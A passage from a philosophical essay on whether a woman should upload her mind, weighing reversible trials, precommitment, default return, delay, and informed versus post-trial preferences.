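She could reduce the difficulty by writing down beforehand what would count as success or failure. She might write that the trial will have failed if she no longer cares whether her friends can refuse her, however happy she is. Franklin and colleagues also recognise preferences about how one's preferences form, so she could agree to be changed by conversation and experience but not by subliminal techniques or edits to her mood. Her friends at home could help her check the result against what she wrote. These precautions protect her present values from gradual change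 she would not notice, but they could also make her reject a discovery that she had been wrong about what mattered to her. She should therefore treat the list as a reason to stop and think, not as a binding verdict.

A guaranteed exit protects people who realise they have made a mistake, but not those who can't, such as an upload whom the operator has adjusted to feel content. Making return the default would help. The operator would have to bring the woman home after a month, and she could go back only if she asked again after a month at home. But if uploading kills the person whose brain is scanned, neither a trial nor an exit can bring her back, even if the person who comes home remembers being her.

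Delay protects against hasty choices and allows time to learn from other people's experience. Yudkowsky similarly wanted an AI to leave options open where it could not predict what humanity would decide. But delay has a downside for anyone who may die before it ends. It also doesn't guarantee a free choice, because the woman could wait ten years for better evidence and find that everyone she loved had gone.

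If the old life remains available, people who refuse to upload have somewhere to live, and uploads can compare their own lives with it. An operator can store a body and a government can keep a hospital open, but neither can require the woman's friends to stay. If everyone else had left town, she would regain only part of her old life by returning to the same house.

None of these procedures permits anyone to force the trial on her. If she is competent and refuses, her refusal applies to a reversible month as well as to a permanent change. An operator who promised to reverse the upload would still be uploading her against her will.

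### Three questions for the woman

Suppose the woman refuses because she wants friends whom nobody designed, and she believes that uploads have hardly any. We can ask what she will want after uploading, what she would want now if fully informed, and what she would say after a reversible month. The answers could depend on whether her belief is true:

| Question | If companies design most of an upload's friends | If uploads mostly befriend each other and visit people at home |
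|---|---|---|
| What will she want after uploading? | To remain an upload | To remain an upload |
| What would she want now if fully informed? | To stay human | To upload |
| What would she say after a reversible month? | Possibly yes, because she has stopped minding | Possibly no, because she is still homesick |

The first answer comes from someone who knows what the life is like, so nobody can dismiss it as ignorant. But in this example that answer is the same in both columns, so the woman can't use approval that the choice itself produces to work out whether she would be entering the life she fears or one she would welcome.

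The second answer changes with the facts because she judges them by the values she already has. It avoids the problem of approval produced by uploading, but nobody can observe a fully informed woman of 40, so somebody has to estimate what she would want. Sobel's and Rosati's doubts apply to that estimate. An operator could also claim to know her informed wishes better than she does. The safest approach is to give her the best information available and let her answer the question herself.

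The third answer comes from an actual person with experience of a reversible one-month trial, so it avoids both the objection that she is ignorant and the doubts about an imaginary adviser. If she agreed to the trial, it also doesn't require overruling her. But the month may have been long enough to change her values, or too short for her to settle in. Either could make her answer in the table differ from that of her fully informed self.

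If the second and third answers conflict, the woman can use Shemmer's requirement to look for the cause. She can explain her change of mind to friends who stayed at home and whom she trusted before she left. If she tells them that uploads argue with her, forget her birthday and sometimes refuse to see her, they can understand why someone who wanted friends like that might go back. If she can say only that she no longer cares who designed her friends, they have good reason to suspect the month changed her values without correcting a mistake. She may still decide to go back, but she should first consider whether the woman who agreed to the trial would have wanted that change.
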